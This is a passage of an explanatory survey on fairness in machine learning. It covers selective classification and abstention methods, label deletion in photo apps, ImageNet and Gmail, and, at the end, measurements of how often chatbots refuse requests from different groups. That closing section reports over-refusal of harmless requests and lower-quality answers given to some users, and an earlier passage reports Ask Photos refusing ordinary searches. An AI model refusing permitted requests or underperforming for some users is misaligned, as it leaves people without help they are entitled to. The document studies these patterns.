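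Sufficiency prevents a group's accuracy from falling as the model abstains more. If the model computes accurate probabilities from sufficient features, a confidence of 0.9 means 90% correct in every group. A group's selective accuracy is then the average confidence of its remaining answers. Raising the confidence threshold removes the answers with the lowest confidence, so the average can't fall. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* proves that abstention improves performance for all groups under this condition. The groups can still differ in accuracy, since their remaining answers might have an average confidence of 0.97 in one group and 0.85 in another.

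Ordinary training doesn't usually produce sufficient features, so the method adds a penalty for how much a person's group still reveals about the outcome. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is hard to compute, and Lee and colleagues use an upper bound instead. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, apply the same bound to models that predict numbers, such as medical costs. Their version works as follows:

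1. Train a network to produce features and, from them, a prediction with an estimate of its uncertainty.
2. Train a separate predictor for each group, using the same features.
3. For each training example, compare the predictor for the person's own group with the predictor for a group drawn at random.
4. Adjust the features to make the difference smaller, then repeat from step 2.

If the predictor for a person's own group is consistently better, the same features mean different things in different groups. The developer needs group labels for training, but the finished model doesn't use them.

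Lee and colleagues tested their method on Adult, CelebA, Civil Comments and CheXpert, and report that it made selective classification fairer. But this evidence is weaker than the theorem. Peters, Crosbie and colleagues (2022), in *[¬Re] Reproducing 'Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency'*, tried to repeat the work, and the "¬" (logical "not") in their title marks the replication as unsuccessful.

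Shah and colleagues define fairness by a criterion they call monotonic selective risk, which requires that the average squared error not rise in any group as coverage falls. They use an artificial example to show how an ordinary model can break this rule. The outcome is *X*₁ + *X*₂ plus random noise, which grows with *X*₂ for the majority, who make up 90% of the population, and shrinks with *X*₂ for the minority. The table gives the expected squared error when *X*₁ is 0.5.

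| | *X*₂ = 0.1 | *X*₂ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.065 | 0.185 |
| Minority | 0.185 | 0.065 |
| Average over everyone | 0.077 | 0.173 |

A model that isn't given anyone's group can learn only the last row. It will therefore abstain at high values of *X*₂, where its predictions for the minority are best, and answer at low values, where they are worst. In this example, estimating uncertainty from *X*₁ alone solves the problem. Each group's error then falls as the model abstains more, although the overall error is slightly higher.

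Full sufficiency is often hard to achieve, so Shah and colleagues prove that a weaker condition is enough. It requires that people with the same features have the same average outcome and variance in every group. A second version of their algorithm penalises departures from this condition directly, without assuming that outcomes are normally distributed.

On a dataset of annual medical expenses, in which men were the minority, one of the networks made larger errors for both sexes as it abstained more without a penalty. With the second algorithm's penalty, errors tended to fall for both. The area under the curve of squared error against coverage, where smaller is better, shrank from 0.0175 to 0.0120 for men and from 0.0129 to 0.0087 for women.

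When predicting violent crime rates in US communities, the first algorithm cut the area from 0.0345 to 0.0296 for communities where at least 20% of residents are Black. For other communities, the area rose slightly, from 0.0040 to 0.0045. Errors tended to fall as coverage fell in both groups, as the criterion requires, but the area for the first group was still more than six times as large. A model can therefore satisfy monotonic selective risk and remain far less accurate for one group.

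### Keeping every group's original accuracy

A rule can equalise error rates between groups by making the model worse for the group it serves best. Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*. The developer starts with an existing classifier, chooses a definition of group fairness and decides how large a gap between groups to tolerate. The method must then keep the gap within that limit while maintaining the classifier's original accuracy for each group, a condition the researchers call "no harm".

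*Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* describes a two-stage procedure. First, an integer program, which is an optimisation over yes-or-no choices, determines whether the classifier should answer or abstain on each training example. This step requires the true outcomes, which aren't known for new cases, so the developer then trains a second model to imitate the integer program's choices. The fairness and no-harm constraints are met exactly on the training examples, but how well they are met on new cases depends on how accurately the second model imitates those choices.

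"No harm" here means only that accuracy does not fall among the answers that remain, since the method can only withhold answers. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of the 100 people in a group. If it withholds 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, it is still right about 45 of the remaining 50, or 90%. This satisfies the constraint, but half of the people who would have received a right answer no longer get one, and whether they are worse off depends on the fallback.

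### Withholding predictions that look discriminatory

A prediction can be confident and still look unfair. Lenders and colleagues built IFAC, a system that treats suspected discrimination as a separate reason to abstain. It first searches the classifier's predictions for patterns that suggest discrimination. In one example, the classifier predicted low incomes more often for Black women aged 30 to 39 in management than for other people of the same age and occupation.

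If a person fits such a pattern, IFAC finds the ten most similar people in a reference group (white men in the income task) and the ten most similar people outside it. It marks the prediction as unfair if the share with a favourable outcome is more than 30 percentage points higher among the ten from the reference group. The next step depends on the classifier's confidence.

| | Confident | Unsure |
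|---|---|---|
| No sign of unfairness | Keep the prediction | Abstain |
| Signs of unfairness | Abstain | Reverse the prediction |

Lenders and colleagues reason that a prediction that is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong, so it is safe to reverse. In their main experiments, they set the thresholds so that IFAC would reverse predictions only if there were more suspect predictions than the limit on abstentions allowed. Otherwise, it would abstain on all of them.

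The experiments compared IFAC with an ordinary confidence threshold at a target coverage of 80%. On ACS Income, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) was 78% accurate with no abstention, 83% with the confidence threshold and 80% with IFAC. The confidence threshold reduced the false negative rate for white men but increased it for other groups, leaving a gap of 40 points between white men and Black women. With IFAC, the largest gap between any two groups was 20 points. On criminal records from Wisconsin, both methods were 65% accurate, and IFAC had a smaller effect on the gaps than it did on ACS Income.

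The margins of error for these results come from splitting one test set into ten parts, so they don't include the variation between trained models, which Cooper and colleagues found to be large.

IFAC also explains its abstentions to a human reviewer. Lenders and colleagues describe two Black women whose low-income predictions IFAC withheld because of the pattern above. Many of the white men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep her prediction. The men compared with the second woman had the same education and hours, so a reviewer might override hers. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers make better decisions with these explanations, and the researchers recommend user studies.

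It is also debatable whether the second prediction is a mistake. If employers pay Black women less than white men for the same work, a low-income prediction may be correct, and reversing it would make the model less accurate. A higher prediction might still be fairer if someone uses it to decide what the woman should earn. But if a lender uses it to decide how much she can repay, it could leave her with too large a loan.

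### Many overlapping groups

A model can treat women fairly on average, and Black people fairly on average, while treating Black women badly. Checking every combination of groups is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly and many contain few people.

Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective omniprediction and fair abstention*, give guarantees for any list of groups chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. They build on omniprediction, which means training one predictor for users with different loss functions. For example, two hospitals may both assign a loss of 1 to an error, while one assigns a loss of 0.2 to an abstention and the other 0.05. Under Chow's rule, the first should answer when the top probability is at least 0.8 and the second when it is at least 0.95. Both can use the same omnipredictor and apply a fixed rule to its output.

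The method has three parts:

1. Specify the groups and the loss functions that future users might have.
2. Train a predictor that is calibrated overall and "multiaccurate", so that its average predicted probability is close to the actual rate of positive cases in every listed group.
3. For each user's loss function, apply a fixed formula that turns the predicted probability into an answer or an abstention.

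*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) notes that earlier work proved that calibration and multiaccuracy together are enough for omniprediction. Casacuberta and Kanade extend the approach to abstention and show that the resulting classifier abstains optimally overall and within each listed group, and is accurate when it answers.

"Optimally" refers to the trade-off between errors and abstentions, not to equality between groups, so the classifier may still abstain more often on a group with more ambiguous cases. Like Chow's rule, the theory assigns the same fixed penalty to every abstention.

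O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, check every subgroup in the data instead of a chosen list. Their method requires that people with identical recorded details receive the same prediction, so the only options for each such group are "yes" for everyone, "no" for everyone, or abstention.

The method tests the first two options against the data. Suppose *T* of the *N* people in a set had the outcome. With no prior information, the estimated rate in the wider population follows a Beta(*T* + 1, *N* − *T* + 1) distribution. From this, the method calculates how many positive cases a new sample of *N* people could plausibly contain. It then proceeds as follows:

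1. If 0 is plausible and *N* is not, predict "no" for everyone in the set.
2. If *N* is plausible and 0 is not, predict "yes" for everyone.
3. If both are plausible, choose the answer that best fits the totals for broader groups, such as all married women in office jobs.
4. If neither is plausible, abstain.

For example, if 3 of 6 identical people had the outcome, the sample is too small to rule out either answer, so the method looks at broader groups. If 51 of 100 had it, the data rule out both answers, and the method abstains. One such set in COMPAS contained 126 defendants, 45% of whom reoffended. All three ordinary models in the study predicted that none of them would reoffend.

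The method abstained on 9.6% of people in COMPAS, 11.3% in a bank marketing dataset and 50.4% in Adult. O'Neill and Costello suggest that Adult may not contain enough information for reliable inference. But the test is also very strict for large sets of identical people. If 50 out of 1,000 such people had high incomes, a new sample with no high earners would be so unlikely that the method would abstain, even though predicting "no" would be right for 95% of them.

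This rule tends to abstain on large sets, whereas a confidence threshold abstains most often on small subgroups, according to O'Neill and Costello. In the Adult dataset, 75% of white people belong to sets of at least 100, compared with 25% of non-white people, so the rule will probably abstain more often on white people. Non-white people will get predictions more often, but those predictions may be based on very few similar cases.

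The study doesn't establish how accurate those predictions would be for new people. On the COMPAS cases where the method gave an answer, it was 77.6% accurate, compared with 67.4% for a decision tree and 68.7% for a neural network. But the researchers gave the method the outcomes of everyone they later tested it on, while the other models trained on 80% of the data. COMPAS has 1,485 sets for 5,388 people, fewer than four people per set, so a method that often predicts each set's most common outcome will score well on those same people. O'Neill and Costello leave testing on separate data to future work.

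### How the methods compare

| Method | What it equalises or guarantees | Is group membership needed at decision time? | What it assumes about abstained cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreuder and Chzhen | Equal rates of positive predictions among people who get an answer, at chosen abstention rates | Yes | Someone handles them accurately and fairly |
| Lee and colleagues | Performance improves in every group as the model abstains | No, only in training | Abstaining is acceptable when errors are costly |
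| Shah and colleagues | Squared error falls in every group as the model abstains | No, only in training | A decision-maker can gather more information or refer the case |
| Yin and colleagues | A chosen fairness measure, with each group's original accuracy maintained | Depends on the inputs to the second model | A human decides |
| Lenders and colleagues | Similar predictions for similar people in different groups | Yes | A reviewer makes good use of the explanation |
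| Casacuberta and Kanade | The best trade-off between errors and abstentions in every listed group | The model's inputs must define the groups | Each one has the same fixed cost |
| O'Neill and Costello | Predictions consistent with the data for every subgroup | Yes, if the subgroups include race or sex | Human review or more data can resolve them |

None of these guarantees covers the final decisions for everyone in a group. Learning to defer comes closer, but it needs data on how people decide the cases the model passes to them.

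### Equal abstention, equal accuracy and high coverage

A designer might want the model to abstain equally often for every group, to be equally accurate across groups when it answers, and to answer most people. These aims conflict when the model separates easy cases from hard ones better in one group than in another, or when one group has more hard cases.

The earlier example has two groups of 1,000 people. The model has a confidence of 0.9 for 800 people in group A and 600 in group B, and 0.7 for the rest. Its confidence is accurate in both groups. The table compares four ways to abstain in this example, with a loss of 1 for each error and 0.2 for each abstention.

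| Rule | Coverage, A / B | Selective accuracy, A / B | Total loss, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer when confidence is at least 0.8 | 80% / 60% | 90% / 90% | 120 / 140 |
| Answer the 800 most confident cases in each group | 80% / 80% | 90% / 85% | 120 / 160 |
| Answer the 600 most confident cases in each group | 60% / 60% | 90% / 90% | 140 / 140 |
| Answer 600 confident and 200 unsure cases in each group | 80% / 80% | 85% / 85% | 160 / 160 |

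The single threshold gives equal accuracy but unequal coverage, and the second rule does the reverse.

The third rule equalises both coverage and accuracy by withholding 200 more predictions from group A, each with a 90% chance of being right. This increases group A's loss from 120 to 140 without helping group B. The last rule equalises both at 80% coverage, but only by withholding 200 of group A's confident predictions and answering its 200 unsure cases instead. Both groups then have a higher loss than under the single threshold. Compared with the second rule, which has the same coverage, the last rule raises group A's loss by 40 and leaves group B's unchanged. This is levelling down, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

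Each group has its own accuracy-coverage curve, which shows the best accuracy a model can reach for that group at each level of coverage. If group A's curve is above group B's, then whatever the algorithm, the two groups can have the same coverage and the same accuracy only if the model performs worse than it could for group A. The alternative is to raise group B's curve, which a new abstention rule can't do by itself but collecting better information about the group's ambiguous cases could.

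Each method gives up something different. Schreuder and Chzhen's method can keep abstention rates equal across groups at high coverage, but it doesn't require equal accuracy. The methods of Lee, Shah and their colleagues let abstention rates vary and require only that each group improves, not that the groups have equal accuracy. Casacuberta and Kanade's method would favour the first rule in the table, because that rule gives each group the lowest possible loss at the stated costs.

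A model can also satisfy a fairness rule without abstaining. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that a single threshold for everyone usually can't satisfy demographic parity, equalized odds or sufficiency. In lending, sufficiency means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group, and that the rate at which refused applicants would have repaid is also the same across groups. An earlier method achieved this by abstaining on some people. The 2026 paper shows how to find the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency and decides every case. The rule uses each person's score and group, and sometimes a random draw.

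A lottery avoids leaving anyone without a decision, but two people with the same score from the same group may get different answers by chance. O'Neill and Costello's method would forbid this if their recorded details were identical, and would abstain on both if the data ruled out a single answer. Which approach is fairer depends partly on what happens after an abstention. If it leads to automatic refusal, applicants lose the chance of a loan that a lottery would have given them.

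## What does deleting a harmful label change?

Deleting a label (output-class removal) prevents a model from applying it to any photo, whereas a model that abstains on one photo can still apply the label to the next. Whether anything else changes depends on how the developer deletes the label and what made it harmful.

### Gorillas in Google Photos

In June 2015, web developer Jacky Alciné noticed that Google Photos had started sorting his pictures by subject. It had recognised his brother's graduation, according to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), but had put photos of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, in a folder called "gorillas".

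Alciné complained on Twitter, and Google apologised. Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, said the company was working on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. Zunger also said that the app had labelled people of all races as dogs (ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015)). The "gorilla" label did more harm because racists have long compared Black people to apes. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) attributes the mistake to a shortage of photos of Black people in the training data.

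Google's immediate fix was to stop using the "gorilla" label. For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*, Simonite (2018) tested the app on more than 40,000 images, including many of animals. The app could find pandas, poodles, baboons and orangutans, but it returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". According to DIYPhotography's *There, I fixed it*, a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" since 2015 and was also blocking the other three words.

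Five years later, *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (Grant and Hill, 2023) reported a smaller test in the New York Times, using 44 images of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. It also found no baboons or orangutans, so Google had probably extended the block since 2018. A spokesman told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

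Apple Photos couldn't find most primates either. When the reporters searched for "gorilla", it returned only photos containing the written word, such as a picture of Gorilla Tape. Apple may also have blocked the words, but it declined to comment.

Apple's gap was already at least four years old. The blog post *suggested searches in apple photos* (2019) describes a search for "gorilla" that found nothing in a library containing photos of gorillas. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a customer on Apple's support forum couldn't find monkeys by name, but a search for "animals" returned the same photos. The app had evidently recognised that they showed animals, and only the narrower word was missing.

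### The two products in 2026

It is unclear whether either company still blocks these words. Google Photos now has a feature called Ask Photos, which uses Google's Gemini models to answer questions about a user's pictures. According to Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance*, the feature is experimental and optional, and people without it can still use classic search. Ask Photos uses classic search for simple terms such as "dogs", so a block in classic search could affect Ask Photos too.

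There is little evidence on primates. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that Ask Photos often fails to find a monkey at the zoo. Users also complained that it couldn't find text in images, so the cause may be poor search rather than a block. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* describes the block as still in place nearly a decade later, but mentions no test. The New York Times's results from 2023 are still the best evidence on both companies' products.

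Google still blocks some searches. In August 2026, Ask Photos refused to search for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026). One user reported that classic search failed too. But searching for "hemp" brought up the same user's cannabis photos, so the app could find the pictures and was blocking only certain words.

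Users who have opted in to Ask Photos can now switch between AI and classic search on the results page (Mangalam (2026), in *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*), so those with photos of gorillas could compare the two. Siddiqui and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google Photos could finally learn to do your photo chores*, found unreleased code that lets Ask Photos find pictures, enhance them and put them in an album after a single request. Missing results may soon matter more, because the album would leave out any animal the search can't find.

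### Three ways to delete a class

A developer can delete a class in three main ways:

- **Blocking at output.** The model calculates its scores as before, but the app doesn't display the forbidden label.
- **Renormalising.** The developer sets the deleted label's score to zero and scales up the other scores so that they sum to one again.
- **Retraining.** The developer removes the class and its examples from the training data, then trains a new model from the beginning.

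Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, give the formula for renormalising. If *p*(*y*) is the original score for label *y*, and *d* is the deleted label, the new score for each remaining label is:

*p*(*y*) / (1 − *p*(*d*))

Suppose an app displays its top label for a photo if that label scores at least 0.5, and it gives these scores to two photos.

| | Gorilla | Chimpanzee | Person | Other |
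|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a person | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Photo of a gorilla | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the developer blocks "gorilla", neither photo gets a label. The person no longer sees the insult, but the app still doesn't recognise that the photo shows a person. The owner of the gorilla photo loses a correct label.

Renormalising divides the person's remaining scores by 0.40, which gives 0.63 for "chimpanzee", 0.25 for "person" and 0.13 for "other". The score for "chimpanzee" was well below the display threshold and is now above it, without any new evidence about the photo, so the person still gets an insulting label. The real gorilla is also labelled "chimpanzee", with a score of 0.70.

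Deleting "chimpanzee" as well would raise the person's score for "person" to 0.67. The label would then be right, but only because the developer had removed every label that the model ranked above it. This may be one reason to block a whole family of words, as Google did, but photos of chimpanzees would then lose their correct label too.

Both methods change only the final scores, so the network still has the confusion it learned. It still gives the person's photo a score of 0.10 for "person". If the company used the network for another purpose, or displayed a broader label such as "animal", the mistake could reappear.

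(Some image taggers score every label separately, so the scores needn't sum to one. Blocking one label then leaves the others unchanged, but "chimpanzee" would still appear on the person's photo if the display threshold were 0.2.)

### What retraining changes

Retraining alters the network, but a model trained without photos of gorillas still has to give a gorilla one of its remaining labels. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without the automobile photos, then tested it on automobiles, which it tended to label as trucks. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise trucks from the network's "truck" score, and it accepted 90% of the automobiles as trucks. When they left the digit 8 out of a set of handwritten digits, the equivalent classifier for the digit 3 accepted 75% of the 8s.

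A retrained photo app would therefore probably label the real gorilla "chimpanzee", and with a higher score than renormalising gives. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues imitate this effect without retraining by multiplying each renormalised score by exp(β*s*), where *s* is the label's similarity to the deleted class and β sets the strength of the adjustment. They then rescale the scores to sum to one. If *s* is 1 for "chimpanzee" and 0 for the other labels, and β is 1, the gorilla photo's score for "chimpanzee" rises from 0.70 to 0.86.

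The old scores don't show how a retrained model would label the photo of the person. It might label the photo correctly. But removing photos of gorillas doesn't add any photos of Black people, so if a shortage of those caused the mistake, the new model might label the person "chimpanzee". A developer who instead added the missing photos of Black people, and confirmed that the new model recognised the people in them, could keep the gorilla label.

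| Method | Photo of a person | Photo of a gorilla |
|---|---|---|
| Block "gorilla" | No label | No label |
| Renormalise | Chimpanzee | Chimpanzee |
| Retrain without gorillas | Depends on the other training photos | Probably chimpanzee |
| Keep the label and correct the confusion | Person | Gorilla |

Retraining a large model takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that need less. These methods adjust an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen a class. Researchers usually develop them because privacy law can require a company to delete someone's data. For unlearning to succeed, *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) requires that the deleted class have a probability of zero and that the other probabilities keep their original proportions. A model that met both conditions exactly would give the same scores as renormalising, including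 the 0.63 for "chimpanzee".

These methods can also leave most of what the network learned intact. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) tested three versions of unlearning on each of the ten CIFAR-10 categories. All three reduced accuracy on the deleted category to 0%, but the category was much easier to recover from the network's internal features than it was after full retraining. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) deleted 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 photo categories and found that existing methods mainly changed the network's last layer.

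Both results concern whether a network can still recognise the deleted class, not whether it confuses people with that class. But they show that a developer can't tell what a network has forgotten by checking which labels are missing.

### The same confusion under other words

The invented example has real counterparts. A Berlin lawyer found that an iPhone had put pictures of Black characters under "Animal". Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch compared one of these pictures with a slightly altered version. Apple's software labelled both versions "People" but only the one with darker-skinned characters "Animal". Google Vision, an image-labelling service for developers, labelled only that version "Mammals". In most of the group's further tests on cartoon characters, darkening the skin was enough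 for Google's service to label a character as an animal.

AlgorithmWatch tested only a small number of cartoons, so its results don't show how often the mistake affects photos of real people. A white colleague's children had also appeared under "Animal" on an iPhone. There is also no evidence that deleting "gorilla" caused the broader labels to appear. But the comparison shows that skin tone could still affect whether these systems labelled someone as an animal.

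In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a photographer describes searching his iPhone for "dog" and finding a portrait of his late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana. Apple Photos had no way to report the mistake or remove her from the results, so she would appear in every search for "dog" unless he deleted the portrait. Blocking the names of primates doesn't prevent this, and blocking "dog" would make the app much less useful. Google Photos already let users remove wrong labels in 2015, which at least gave the affected person some control.

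Newer models can mistake a person for a gorilla even without a list of labels. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) tested Gemma-3, a Google model that describes images in ordinary sentences. It correctly described a portrait as an elderly man, but described the same portrait as "a very old proboscis monkey" when it was rotated by 90 degrees and as a gorilla when it was upside down. One portrait isn't evidence of a difference between racial groups. But filtering out the word "gorilla" wouldn't fully solve the problem, because such a model could still describe a person as having a muzzle and fur.

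Web search provides an older parallel. In 2012, the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble wrote that the first Google result for "Black girls" was a pornographic site. Such sites soon disappeared from those results, but The Markup later reported that Google hadn't fixed the underlying problem in its algorithms.

### Was the block a mistake?

The block is a weak repair, but a company that considers the insult far worse than a failed search could reasonably keep it. Google Photos has more than 1.5 billion monthly users, according to Shah, and stores trillions of files. If a much better model labeled people as gorillas in only one of every 100 million photos of people, a trillion such photos would still produce 10,000 insults. Few people have photos of gorillas, and those who do can usually find them by date or place.

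People who need the missing words, such as zoo staff and wildlife photographers, lose the most. Blind people may also lose information, because image tags often supply the text descriptions they use, as *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* notes. Deleting the label protects Black users from one insult, but it doesn't give them the better recognition that Google promised in 2015. Google would have to do that work as well, and an outsider can't check whether it has by searching for "gorilla".

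A less drastic option is to require more confidence before showing a sensitive label. AlgorithmWatch found in 2020 that Google's service labelled a thermometer "gun" when a dark-skinned hand held it and "tool" after the group lightened the skin in the image. Google responded by showing "gun" only when the software's confidence was high, according to Kayser-Bril. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.9 for "gorilla" would withhold the label from the person and keep it for the gorilla. But the person would still be labelled "gorilla" if the model gave their photo a score of 0.95.

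In the New York Times test, a search for "gorillas" in Amazon Photos instead returned a range of primates. This is less useful than an exact match, but people could still find their pictures. The broader category doesn't protect a person whom the model confuses with primates in general.

### Labels for things a photo can't show

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* points out that neither the word "gorillas" nor a photo of Black people is a problem alone. The harm came from pairing them. By contrast, according to research the paper cites, tags for gender, emotion, character and attractiveness refer to properties that can't be determined from someone's appearance. If that is right, no amount of training data can make such a tag reliable, and deleting it doesn't discard knowledge the model had.

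In February 2020, Google's Cloud Vision service stopped labelling people as "man" or "woman" and began using "person". Google told developers that a person's gender can't be inferred from appearance and that the labels could reinforce unfair bias, according to Business Insider (Ghosh, 2020, *Google AI will no longer use gender labels like 'woman' or 'man' on images of people to avoid bias*). The change mainly hurt developers whose software sorted or counted photos by apparent gender. One objected that people can nearly always tell men from women, so an algorithm could too.

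That objection treats agreement between observers as accuracy. An observer can often guess correctly, but the errors mostly affect people whose appearance doesn't match what others expect, including many transgender people. High average accuracy would therefore hide a group for whom the label is often wrong. The argument from invalidity also covers people who are neither men nor women, for whom a model with only two gender labels has no correct output.

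Google applied the principle unevenly. Cloud Vision's face detection kept estimating whether people showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise, although emotion is on the same list of properties that appearance can't establish. Deleting the gender labels doesn't remove what a network has learned about gender. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* explains that a tagger with no gender labels may still associate long hair with being a nurse, and so apply "nurse" to female doctors. A model that writes its own descriptions can also reintroduce the deleted categories. Gemma-3's description of the upright portrait mentioned the man's sex and his "pensive or somber expression".

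### Microsoft's retirement of face attributes

In June 2022, Microsoft announced that its facial analysis service would stop inferring emotional states, gender, age, smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up. Bird (2022), in Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, says customers could use any of these inferences to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. Bird also says that there was no scientific consensus on what emotions are, and doubts that a link between facial expression and feeling would hold across regions and groups.

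The first reason, validity, can't justify removing every label on the list. A beard is usually visible in a photo, and software can be right or wrong about it. Removing that label is a precaution against misuse, more like Google's removal of the gorilla label than its removal of gender labels.

New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had a year to stop using the features. Microsoft made an exception for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people. Sighted people see faces without knowing what others feel, and a blind person may reasonably want the same imperfect information, even though inferring feelings from faces is no more valid for blind users than for advertisers. The exception is easiest to defend if the app describes the expression ("smiling") and leaves the user to judge the feeling ("happy").

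The European Union has also restricted some uses by law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from people's faces or other biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Person categories in ImageNet

Deleting a class from a training dataset can affect every model later trained on that dataset. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and so inherited slurs and insults as labels for photos of people. In 2019, the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford drew attention to this with ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied these categories to visitors' uploaded photos.

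In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2020) examined all 2,832 categories of people in ImageNet. They judged 1,593 unsafe because the word was offensive in itself or could be in some contexts. Of the other 1,239, they found only 158 that described something readily visible. Nobody can tell by looking whether someone is a philanthropist, for instance, so photos with that label will mostly reflect stereotypes of philanthropists.

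The team therefore had two separate grounds for deleting a label. Some labels, such as slurs, are unacceptable even if every annotator agrees on which photos they fit. Others, such as "philanthropist", are inoffensive, but no one can tell from a photo whether they apply.

Removing the unsafe categories also removed about 600,000 images. Researchers lost data for studying photos of people, and the public lost some evidence of how earlier models had learned to classify people. Crawford and Paglen argue in *Excavating AI* (2019) that erasing a dataset makes it harder to trace how its assumptions spread to newer systems. Keeping a restricted archive for researchers would reduce that loss without supplying the labels for further training.

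The deletion had limited reach. The version of ImageNet most researchers use has 1,000 categories, and only three are types of people: baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. The 2021 release of the full collection left out about 2,700 of the categories of people, but this didn't change the copies researchers had already downloaded or the models they had trained.

### Pronouns in Gmail

Google's decision about pronouns in Gmail is harder to classify. Smart Compose, introduced in 2018, suggests how to finish a sentence as someone types. When a Google researcher wrote about meeting an investor the following week, Smart Compose suggested asking "Do you want to meet him?" Google tried several remedies, found none satisfactory, and blocked suggestions containing gendered pronouns. *Fearful of bias, Google blocks gender-based pronouns from new AI tool* (Dave, Reuters, 2018) reports that the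 ban affected fewer than 1% of cases where Smart Compose would have suggested something.

The argument from invalidity works well in the investor example, because nothing in the sentence reveals the investor's gender. Deleting gendered pronouns from the suggestions also prevents errors that a confidence threshold would let through. Suppose 95% of the nurses people write about are women. A model with accurate probabilities would suggest "her" with a confidence of 0.95, so the suggestion would pass a threshold of 0.9 and be wrong for every male nurse.

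But the ban also covers sentences that make the person's gender clear. If someone writes "My mother is in town", the software could suggest "Do you want to meet her?" without guessing. Everyone who uses the feature loses those suggestions, though they only have to type a few more characters. Google could have kept the suggestions by allowing a gendered pronoun only when the email had already established the person's gender, but the software would sometimes have misjudged when that was the case.

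Google Translate took another approach the same year. Turkish uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", and the service had been choosing a gender for each English translation. It began showing both versions for some phrases instead (Kuczmarski, *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, 2018). This keeps the useful output and lets users choose, since they may know which gender is meant. Showing both would be clumsier for email suggestions, which have to be short enough to accept at a glance.

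It is unclear whether Smart Compose still blocks these pronouns. Gmail can now also draft whole messages with Gemini, where a similar ban would be hard to maintain because a reply often has to refer to people whom earlier emails called "he" or "she".

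## Which groups do chatbots and content filters refuse most?

No group has the highest refusal rate in every test. The answer depends on the model, the kind of request, and whether "group" means the people asking or the people they ask about. Research on biased refusals often mixes these two meanings, although a high refusal rate can be bad for a group in one case and good for it in the other.

### The asker and the subject

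If a chatbot refuses 10% of one group's questions and 3% of the same questions from everyone else, the first group gets worse service. The refusal rate works like an abstention rate, and the fallback is whatever the user does next, such as rewording the question, searching the web or giving up.

If a chatbot refuses to write an essay arguing that one ethnic group is unfit for skilled work but writes the same essay about another, the first group has the higher refusal rate and the better protection.

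Refusing a request about a group protects the group only if the request is abusive. A chatbot that won't summarise the history of a group's religion protects nobody and makes the group harder to learn about.

| What differs | Harmless requests | Abusive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The group refused more often gets worse service | The group refused less often can misuse the model more easily |
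| Whom the request is about | The group refused more often is harder to learn or write about | The group refused less often has less protection |

People may also ask about a group they belong to, as when a transgender person asks about hormone treatment. Records of real conversations make it hard to tell whether a refusal depends on who is asking or what they ask about, because different groups of users ask about different things. Most researchers therefore repeat one request and change only the words that identify a person or group.

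Conversation records are more useful for measuring how refusals affect users. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared what users did after a model refused a prompt with what they did after the same model answered an almost identical one. The data covered 15 models in two public collections of conversations. For about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal reduced later engagement by 3 to 17 percentage points. The rest showed no clear effect. One model had a positive estimate, which Kireyev traced to users who kept retrying the refused request, so continued use doesn't mean that a refusal did no harm.

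### Users who describe themselves

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short biography of an invented user before each question and counted a response as a refusal if the model chose none of the answers.

| Biography before the question | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
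|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, more educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
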